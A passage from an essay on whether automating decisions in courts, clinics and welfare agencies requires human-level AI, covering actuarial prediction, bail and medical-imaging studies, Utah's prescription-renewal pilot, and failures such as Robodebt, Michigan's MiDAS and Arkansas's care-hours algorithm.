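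Dawes thought people were good at choosing which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. Someone has to know that college grades predict success in graduate school before a formula can use them. Building a narrow system may therefore take general intelligence even if running it does not. An institution can use its experts' knowledge without asking them to decide each case.

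These studies have limited bearing on the second premise because they compare predictions that researchers could later check, such as a relapse or a grade, rather than verdicts such as whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person". A prediction also doesn't settle what to do. A formula may estimate that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, but someone still has to decide whether 20% is too high. An institution can make that judgement once, as a matter of policy, by setting a threshold for all defendants.

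### The broken leg

Meehl also raised the best-known objection to his own findings. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, field and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the formula, despite its excellent record.

In a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl explained why the formula leaves out broken legs. They are so rare that a researcher with several hundred past cases may not have seen one. Even without statistics, we can confidently use the fact that a professor has a broken leg, because we know that a broken leg makes it hard to move about and that going to the cinema requires moving about. The welfare officer needed the same kind of knowledge to see why a closed bridge excuses a missed appointment.

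Although the broken leg looks like strong support for the second premise, Meehl advised people to overrule a formula "very, very seldom", unless the case was as clear as a broken leg. People often mistake ordinary facts for such exceptions. A parole officer may believe that a prisoner's new girlfriend changes his chance of reoffending, when prisoners with new girlfriends reoffend as often as the rest. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

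A general intelligence can therefore recognise exceptions that no formula contains and still do worse overall, because it also mistakes ordinary cases for exceptions. This is a reason not to leave every case to human discretion, but the formula will still predict that the professor with a broken leg will go to the cinema. The overall result is only an average over all cases, so an institution that could tell obvious exceptions from imagined ones would do better than either the formula or the clinician.

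### Bail in New York

The strongest evidence from a court comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of about 555,000 bail cases in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. State law required judges to consider only this risk, so the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict it from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex. They then tested the model on cases it had not seen.

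The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation, basing the decisions on the model's predictions could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

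Such figures are hard to obtain because outcomes are known only for released defendants, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. If the model recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, the records contain no outcome to check the recommendation against. Researchers could estimate the outcome from released defendants with the same charge, age and record, but the judge may have jailed this man because of something missing from the data, such as a threat he made in the courtroom. He would then be riskier than the defendants he is compared with, and the comparison would make the model's recommendation look better than it was. Dawes's study of graduate students has the same problem, since rejected applicants never received ratings from their teachers.

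Kleinberg and his co-authors tested their model using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, even though the courts assign them similar cases. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The model chooses ten of the 90 to jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. Everyone in both groups was released, so the researchers know their outcomes and don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done. The model could have matched the stricter judges' reduction in failures to appear while jailing roughly half as many additional people.

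In this test, the model can jail people whom lenient judges released but cannot release people whom they jailed. The larger figures of 24.7% and 41.9% do depend on guesses about jailed defendants, which the researchers based on similar people who went free. When they made much more pessimistic assumptions, under which jailed defendants were far riskier than they looked, the reductions fell to about 14% and 19%.

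The judges had information that the model lacked, because they could watch the defendant, read the file and listen to the lawyers. If they had used this information mainly to spot broken-leg cases, they should have beaten the model on at least some groups of defendants. But a second model, trained to predict the judges' decisions, made better decisions than the judges themselves. As with Dawes's experts, the judges' departures from their usual policy seem to have been mostly noise.

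That result is an average, so judges may still sometimes save a life because they read a threat in a police file. The study was also a simulation. In actual use, judges can ignore a score, a legislature may care about harms other than missed court dates, and risk scores have had failures. But the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that predicting flight requires a system as generally capable as a judge.

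### Machines that read medical images

Some narrow systems make diagnoses in real clinics with no doctor involved. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

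Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the main trial in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and obtained full results for 819. They checked the software's results against those of specialists at a reading centre, who had better images. The software detected 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). It could produce a result for 96.1% of patients. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but the researchers set the minimum acceptable results in advance.

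The task was narrow partly because the designers excluded many patients and eye diseases. The trial enrolled only adults with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA's conditions also rule out people with persistent blurred vision or floaters, people who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, and pregnant women, whose retinopathy can worsen quickly. The software does not check for glaucoma or other eye diseases, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

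Those exclusions replace much of the judgement an ophthalmologist would otherwise need to exercise. A clinic can check them with a short list of questions, and neither the staff nor the software needs to understand why floaters matter. The errors also do fairly little harm. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist, and a missed case can usually be caught a year later because the disease tends to progress slowly.

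Many patients would otherwise not be examined at all. In a trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) offered half of them an autonomous eye examination during an ordinary diabetes appointment and gave the others the usual referral to an eye doctor. Every patient in the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% in the second. A system that misses 13% of disease may still find more of it than specialists do, because most patients never visit a specialist.

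Chest X-rays are harder because they can show many different abnormalities. One approach is to have software report only the X-rays it classifies as clearly normal and pass the rest to a radiologist. The Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for such a system in 2022. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a higher share than the radiologists' original reports did. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it would have handled about 8% of the workload on its own.

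The same group found a less encouraging result in 2024, when it tested a commercial tool on 1,961 Danish patients. The researchers adjusted the tool to miss the same share of abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports had, but its mistakes were more serious. It missed critical findings in 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. A hospital that automates reports on normal X-rays therefore has to check which abnormalities the software misses as well as how many.

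Breast screening has produced larger trials, although their software has usually had less authority. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read the lower-risk images while two read the rest. This cut the reading workload by 44%. In results published in 2026, the software group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. These are cancers that appear between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them. The difference could be due to chance, but the software group did not do noticeably worse. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial supports using software to decide which ones need a second reader, but doesn't show that screening would be safe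 without radiologists.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's trial with Doctronic applies the same idea to prescription renewals, where the inputs are messier. A retinal photograph contains nearly everything IDx-DR needs, but a renewal can depend on anything that has happened to the patient since the last one.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to a fixed list of drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma, depression and high cholesterol. The office says the list leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and anything that requires routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is not entirely clear, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the office notes that kidney tests are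 relevant. The office also proposed requiring a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

The agreement provides several ways for a case to reach a physician. A patient has to photograph the pill bottle or its label, and the system compares it with the national pharmacy database. If the database shows a newer prescription at a different dose, the case goes to a physician. The chatbot then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It refers cases that fall outside clinical guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. The patient can request a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist who receives the order. But if the system cannot identify the patient or read the prescription, it offers only an email address for technical support,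 which does little for a patient who has run out of pills.

Some of these checks require almost no intelligence; any database program can detect that two doses differ. Others are closer to the broken leg example. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's chatbot asks about new side effects, but the patient may not think of the headache as one.

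Doctronic supported its proposal with its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. That study did not test renewals, so the state planned to introduce automation in phases. Physicians would check the first 250 patients' prescriptions before they went to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, and then review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the office must approve the move. The state has also removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, from the list.

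The change makes sense statistically. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients would provide little more than one case per drug on average, and most would probably be taking the same few common drugs. Even if none of the 250 prescriptions in a group led to a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or about one in 83 renewals. Exceptional cases are uncommon, so a test of this size may contain very few.

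The early results are encouraging but limited. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and the physicians as minor to moderate risks at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them later.

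Fierce Healthcare also reported that, over the same five months in which physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, either the first reviewer or a second one found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second figure could not be lower than the first, because the second physician looked only at cases in which the first had asked for more information. Mistakes that the first physician and the software both made would therefore go undetected. The higher figure does suggest that many of the disagreements were matters on which doctors differ. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, similarly describes reviewers as agreeing with the system as often as with each other.

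In its slides, the state called the system's overcaution "good", but Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save patients time, but a system that refers fewer harmless cases will usually refer fewer dangerous ones too.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined the medical board's request to suspend the pilot, though the state can change or cancel it at any time. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The first agreement runs until October 2026, and the state has to decide whether to extend it. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced more health care pilots, along with outside evaluators, on 5 October.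 According to Holland & Knight, one of the new systems, from August AI, also renews prescriptions, after first screening patients for suicidal thoughts.

A physician still approves every renewal, so the trial cannot yet show how safe the system would be on its own. If the system does recognise unusual cases, that may be partly because the chatbot has a wide command of language. Most narrow systems lack this ability, but it is still well short of human-level AI.

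### What a good referral is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much accuracy depends on recognising exceptional cases. An agency decides 10,000 cases a year, of which 2%, or 200, are exceptional. Its officials get 5% of the ordinary cases and 20% of the exceptional ones wrong. Software gets 3% of the ordinary cases wrong, but it gets every exceptional case wrong unless it refers the case to an official.

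In the first arrangement, officials decide everything. In the second, the software decides everything because it recognises no exceptional cases. In the third, the software refers 160 of the 200 exceptional cases to officials, along with 800 ordinary ones by mistake, so officials decide 960 cases instead of 10,000.

| Arrangement | Errors in ordinary cases | Errors in exceptional cases | Total errors |
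|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide everything | 490 | 40 | 530 |
| Software recognises no exceptional cases | 294 | 200 | 494 |
| Software refers 160 of the 200 exceptional cases | 310 | 72 | 382 |

Even when the software recognises no exceptional cases, it makes fewer errors in total than the officials, so an agency that counted only total errors would call it an improvement. But it makes five times as many errors as the officials in exceptional cases, where people may have the most to lose. If an error in an exceptional case does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the officials do less harm overall than this software.

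With referrals, the software remains the better choice until an exceptional error is about 5.6 times as harmful as an ordinary one. That is probably good enough for small overpayments that the agency can correct, but not for bail, where one exceptional case may involve a killing.

The agency might find 960 referrals too many, since five in six are ordinary cases. Suppose it adjusts the software to refer only 300 ordinary cases, and referrals of exceptional cases fall to 100 as a result. Officials then have 400 cases to decide, but errors in exceptional cases rise from 72 to 120. Doctronic would face the same trade-off if it made its system less cautious. The calculation assumes that officials decide referred cases as well as they decide cases now. Whether they do depends on how the agency organises human review.

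The comparison also depends on how rare exceptional cases are. If 10% of the cases were exceptional and the software recognised none of them, it would make 1,270 errors, compared with 650 for the officials. Narrow automation can therefore be safe when exceptional cases are rare enough, when mistakes in them are easy to correct, or when the system can detect them and pass them on. The disagreement over the second premise is largely about the last condition, and whether detection needs general intelligence depends on the kind of decision.

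Automating retinal screening safely mostly does not require human-level AI. Doctors know the main reasons a patient might be unsuitable, and clinic staff can ask about them before taking a photograph. Software can also measure whether an image is blurred or unlike the images in its training data. This kind of check is less useful for decisions about people, because a defendant who has threatened a witness may still have a typical age, charge and criminal record.

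In other cases, the obstacle is missing information, and better records can make a narrow system safer without making it more intelligent. If a hospital's discharge note never reaches Doctronic and the patient doesn't mention the change, even a superhuman doctor in Doctronic's position could not know about it. The Utah office proposed encouraging patients to share their health records or talk to a clinician in a free online appointment.

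The second premise is most plausible when the decisive fact is available but nobody could have listed it beforehand, as with the threat in the police file. A program could search for words such as "kill", but the man may have written only that he knows which school her daughter attends. Recognising that as a threat takes a broad command of language and some understanding of what people imply. A bail-scoring program has neither, but a system could have both without being human-level AI.

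## When rules are turned into software: welfare payments

Some of the worst failures of automated government have involved welfare payments, which look easier to automate than bail decisions or prescription renewals because most of the work is arithmetic. Three of these failures, in Australia, Michigan and Arkansas, came from software that did simple sums or followed written rules. More intelligent software would not obviously have prevented them, because intelligent people chose the rules, and in Australia lawyers had warned those people of the problem.

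### Discretion moves into the code

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how large Dutch agencies had moved discretion from front-line officials to the people who design their computer systems. In one of their examples, student grants, officials once knew many applicants and decided each grant on the student's circumstances, sometimes on poor grounds. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

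The grants office began to use computers in the 1960s, and to automate each step it had to standardise the earlier ones. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. An official considered the application only if the student objected.

Software designers still had to exercise discretion, because laws contain vague terms and a program needs exact ones. A designer who misreads a rule harms everyone the rule affects, rather than only the people on one caseworker's caseload. The designers of the Dutch student finance system, for instance, adopted a reading of the travel expenses rules that an administrative court later rejected. In Colorado in the mid-2000s, coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, and pregnant women were among those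 who wrongly lost health cover.

Bovens and Zouridis saw real gains in the change, since a computer's decision does not depend on whether an official saw the applicant arrive by car. They worried mainly about rigidity. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing, but the automated system introduced in 1990 did not allow this. They proposed hardship clauses for unusual cases, public access to the decision rules, and parliamentary checks on how agencies turn laws into code.

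They also expected computers to make the execution of the law match the law almost perfectly. That was too optimistic, because software applies an unlawful rule as consistently as a lawful one.

### Robodebt

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme to find people who had reported too little. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

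Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes how the Department of Human Services first compared the income people had reported with tax office records. The tax records usually gave a total for the year, but benefit entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. If this average was higher than the income a person had reported while on benefits, the system treated the difference as undeclared earnings.

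The department then wrote to the person to ask for an explanation. Previously, its staff had often obtained payslips from employers before raising a debt. Now the person had to find the payslips, sometimes from several years earlier, and if they sent none, the system used the average. In effect, people had to disprove the debts, even though the law required the department to prove them. Finally, the department sent a debt notice, often with a 10% penalty, and collected the money from benefits or tax refunds or through private debt collectors.

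A simplified example shows how an honest person could end up in debt. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. She receives A$6,500, which is the correct amount.

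Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been A$50 a fortnight, so the system calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. It sends her a bill for A$5,850. The table compares her with two people who earned the same amount in the year and also received 13 full payments, but concealed their earnings.

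| Person | Earnings | True overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | A$2,000 a fortnight, only while off benefits | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Tom | A$2,000 a fortnight, only while on benefits | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |
| Ana | A$1,000 every fortnight | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the correct result for Ana, whose earnings are steady, but it charges Tom too little and gives Mia a debt when she owes nothing. No system, however intelligent, could distinguish the three cases using only the annual total, but their payslips would immediately show the difference.

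Uneven earnings were common in this population. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme's data for the later inquiry, wrote in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year does not match the tax year. Averaging also contradicted decades of policy on how benefits should treat earnings. Whiteford told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had warned about the method in 2017, although he thought the government could not possibly have used it.

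By late 2016, according to the legal magazine LSJ, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about as many as staff had handled in a year. Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. So each successful appeal cancelled only one debt, and the scheme kept issuing others under the same rule. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had billed.

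A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023 after hearing from 115 witnesses. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the Commission concluded the scheme's conflict with social security law was known from the start.

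The Commission made 57 recommendations, including a legal framework under which agencies would explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules behind them. According to SBS, Commissioner Catherine Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred raising welfare payments. People affected by Robodebt had already won A$112 million in a class action, on top of refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

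### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake about income, but its software also decided what people had intended. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched for discrepancies between claimants' records and employers' reports. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it could accuse a person of fraud, find them guilty and start collecting a penalty with no human involved.

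In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." The judge wrote that when the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper, and if they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. The form did not warn them that not replying would count as fraud. Those who replied could still incriminate themselves by choosing certain multiple-choice answers, even if they stated that the mistake was unintentional.

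The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take their tax refunds and then their wages. Many people learned of the finding too late to appeal, and appealing on time did not always help. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court described how Grant Bauserman promptly disputed a demand for $19,910. The agency took his tax refund anyway, and only later accepted that he owed nothing and had not concealed anything.

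After the agency stopped making automatic findings, it began to review the ones it had made. Associated Press (2017) reported that 93% of the first 20,000 or so cases that the computer had decided alone were wrong. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for cases that nobody had appealed.

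| How the agency decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid people who had not intended to commit fraud, so these figures do not mean that 85% of the people were entitled to all the money they had received. MiDAS could not distinguish such overpayments from fraud because it had no means of assessing intent. This was partly a failure of judgement, but a human-level AI following the same instruction to treat silence as fraud would have made the same finding.

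Human involvement was not enough either. Investigators' cases were reversed less often, possibly because the agency sent them a different mix of cases. Staff also followed the same decision rules as the computer. About halfway through its review of the cases with some staff involvement, the agency reported that 72% of the reversed findings had relied on averaged quarterly wages. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) adds that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed this practice, so the agency reversed such findings unless an employer could supply weekly figures. Some findings were therefore reversed because evidence was missing, not because the claimant was proven innocent.

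The court rulings have been less clear than the statistics. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state if it had taken their property without a fair process, and the state settled Bauserman's class action later that year. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases broke any clearly established law.

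### Care hours in Arkansas

In Arkansas, software gave disabled people too little help and no usable explanation. The state's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance mainly for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people at home. Nurses used to set the number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. According to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), the state paid his parents for 56 hours of care a week, based on a nurse's assessment.

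In January 2016 Arkansas replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm that calculated hours of care from survey answers. Ledgerwood and others sued, and Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records their claim that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, reports that about 4,000 of the programme's 8,000 members faced cuts. State officials replied that many other people had gained hours.

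Some cuts resulted from the formula working as designed, but others were mistakes. The Markup (2020) reported that the company that installed the algorithm had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The error was discovered only because of the lawsuit. Someone whose hours fell could not tell whether the formula gave their condition less weight or the program had handled it wrongly. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), De Liban also found that the state had not estimated the size of the cuts before making them.

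The courts focused on how the state had adopted the algorithm. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the claimants' hours. The trial judge later ruled that the state had not given the public adequate notice of the change, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order* reports. Proper notice would have let people object, but it would not have corrected the errors in the code.

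Arkansas could not easily go back to having nurses set people's hours. The federal Medicaid agency told the state that it would not approve a "subjective" method such as professional discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The agency had some reason for concern, since two nurses might give the same person different hours. But nurses' errors would at least vary, whereas the coding error consistently worked against people with the same conditions. De Liban writes that the legislature eventually told the state to abandon the algorithm.

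### Germany's limit on automation

German law tries to prevent failures of this kind by limiting which decisions a computer may take. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an agency to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An agency uses discretion when, for example, it chooses whether to close a restaurant that has broken hygiene rules. A margin of assessment is the freedom to decide whether a vague condition applies, with only limited review by the courts, as when examiners grade an oral exam.

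Bovens and Zouridis similarly observed that laws of the form "if this, then that" are much easier to automate than laws that list interests for an official to weigh. The rule also fits the first premise of the argument for human-level AI, because it has people make many of the decisions that most need judgement.

But section 35a would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Australian law already allowed computers to make social security decisions, which satisfies the first condition. The second is also met, because the amount Mia earned in a fortnight is a matter of fact and the reduction in her benefit is arithmetic. The German rule would have kept the computer from deciding whether to waive a debt because of special circumstances, but by then the false debt would already exist.

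A legislature can also satisfy the rule by removing the discretion. Arkansas did this when it replaced the nurses with a formula, and the Netherlands did something similar in 1990 when it replaced individual judgements on speeding with fixed fines. Michigan's fraud findings are harder to classify. Deciding what someone intended takes judgement in the ordinary sense, but a German court might treat intent as a question of fact that it can review in full, with no protected margin of assessment.

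Other German rules would have been more useful. An agency must investigate the facts itself, and if it automates a decision, it must consider relevant information the person provides that the automatic process would miss. German welfare agencies work under a separate social code, which permits full automation only where nothing about the individual case calls for an official. If Australia's department had followed rules like these, it would have looked for Mia's payslips. But a better rule may not help if an agency is willing to ignore it. Australian law already required the department to establish that a debt existed, and the department raised debts without doing so.

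Australia is still changing its law. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate and what personal information they use. People would learn from these policies that a computer was involved, but not necessarily that it had averaged their income. The 2026 bill on disability insurance would let computers exercise discretion, which Germany's section 35a forbids. Kate Chaney's private member's bill would bring Australia closer to the German position.

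### Were these failures of automation?

Defenders of automation can reply that the fault lay in the policies rather than in their automation. Averaging annual income would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done it by hand, and Michigan's managers chose to treat a failure to respond as fraud. On this view, the remedy is to obey the law, and these cases are no reason to distrust software that applies a lawful rule.

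The reply is right about where the rules came from, and this counts against the idea that these agencies needed smarter machines. It does not cover Arkansas, where the coding error made the program depart from its own formula. It also leaves out the scale that software made possible. Australian staff could not have sent 20,000 notices a week if they had checked each one, so checking would have kept an unlawful policy small.

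Human reluctance can slow a bad policy too. According to the *Cahoo* opinion, a consultancy advised Michigan's agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. The consultancy also recommended that an examiner review the computer's proposed decisions, but the agency automated the findings, so staff reluctance no longer slowed them. The automated system, MiDAS, issued its findings mostly at night. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

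Lawfulness is also a weaker safeguard than the reply assumes, because a parliament can make a calculation lawful without making it more accurate. In late 2025 Australia retrospectively validated income apportionment, a method separate from Robodebt and older than it, which had unlawfully spread earnings shown on payslips across benefit fortnights. This method used better evidence than Robodebt, but it could still assign earnings to the wrong fortnight, and the new law did not change any of the calculations.

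Both agencies could have found their worst errors with ordinary tests that required no AI. Australia could have taken a thousand past claimants whose payslips it already held and compared their true debts with the debts calculated by averaging. Arkansas could have run its formula on everyone in the programme before cutting anyone's hours, and then asked why people with cerebral palsy were losing so many hours. A faulty rule is in one way easier to repair than the scattered mistakes of many officials, because one change to the code corrects it for everyone, but someone has to look for the fault and be willing to act on it.

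American states are about to automate more decisions of this sort. New work-reporting rules for Medicaid take effect in January 2027, and Axios reports that states are using AI for some of the extra checking. Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026) warns that millions of people are likely to lose cover under the rules themselves, and that millions more could lose it through red tape or administrative errors. If a state treats a missing form as proof that someone did not work, a language model will cut off a person who worked every week but never received the letter asking for the form, even if the model is better than MiDAS at reading an untidy payslip.

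## When a prediction takes the place of a decision

The software behind Robodebt applied a rule that people had written. In machine learning, developers instead give software records of past cases, and it calculates which facts about people were associated with a later event, such as an arrest or an unpaid loan. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use the term predictive optimisation for deciding how to treat a person now based on a machine-learned prediction about their future.

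The definition of predictive optimisation leaves out a lot of automation. It covers a university that uses software to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. It doesn't cover a university that admits everyone above a certain test score, because that is applying a written rule. Nor does it cover software trained to copy admissions officers, which imitates their past judgements and predicts nothing about the applicants. Retinal screening doesn't qualify either, because it looks for a disease the patient already has.

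Wang and her co-authors found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages. They examined eight, including tools for bail, child protection, hiring and lending, and raised seven objections to them. They report at least partial evidence that every objection applies to all eight tools. Some of that evidence is indirect, because several companies had disclosed so little that the researchers had to reason from similar systems.

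They also argue that no technical fix can remove the objections. If so, waiting for more intelligent software would not help. But some of the objections would be much weaker if the software knew more about the world, while others would apply even to a superhuman system.

### Where more intelligence would help

One objection is that institutions often apply a model to people unlike those in its training data. Developers based the Public Safety Assessment, an American bail score, on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, according to Wang and colleagues, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as it was in those cases. The same score may therefore correspond to very little danger there, and courts that follow it detain too many people.

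A hospital tool had a similar problem. In 2017 Epic, a large American health-records company, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

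*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right. Epic replied that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it, and later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

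The researchers found the fault by comparing alerts with patient records, which any hospital with enough records and staff could do before switching the model on. A more intelligent system might detect that a hospital was unfamiliar, as a newly arrived doctor would, but hospitals can make this comparison without one.

General knowledge would help more with another objection, that a good prediction may lead to a bad decision. One model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital. Doctors had often sent these patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home early would take away the care that protected them. The danger of asthma is well known, so most doctors would see the mistake at once, and a current language model might detect it too.

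Predictions can also come true because people act on them. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives unemployment as an example of such a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a job centre gives less help to people whom software rates as unlikely to find work, fewer of them will find work, and the software's predictions will look accurate.

The job centre may know that this can happen and still not know whom to help. Suppose a college wants to offer tutoring to students who are likely to leave. One student is failing mathematics, and another is about to move to another city. Both may leave, but tutoring can help only the first. To learn which students benefit, the college has to offer tutoring to some and not to others, then wait for the results. A human-level AI could design a better trial, but the college would still have to run it.

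### How predictable people's lives are

Predictions about people may also be inaccurate because their futures are hard to foresee. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested this with the Fragile Families Challenge in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and had visited the children's homes.

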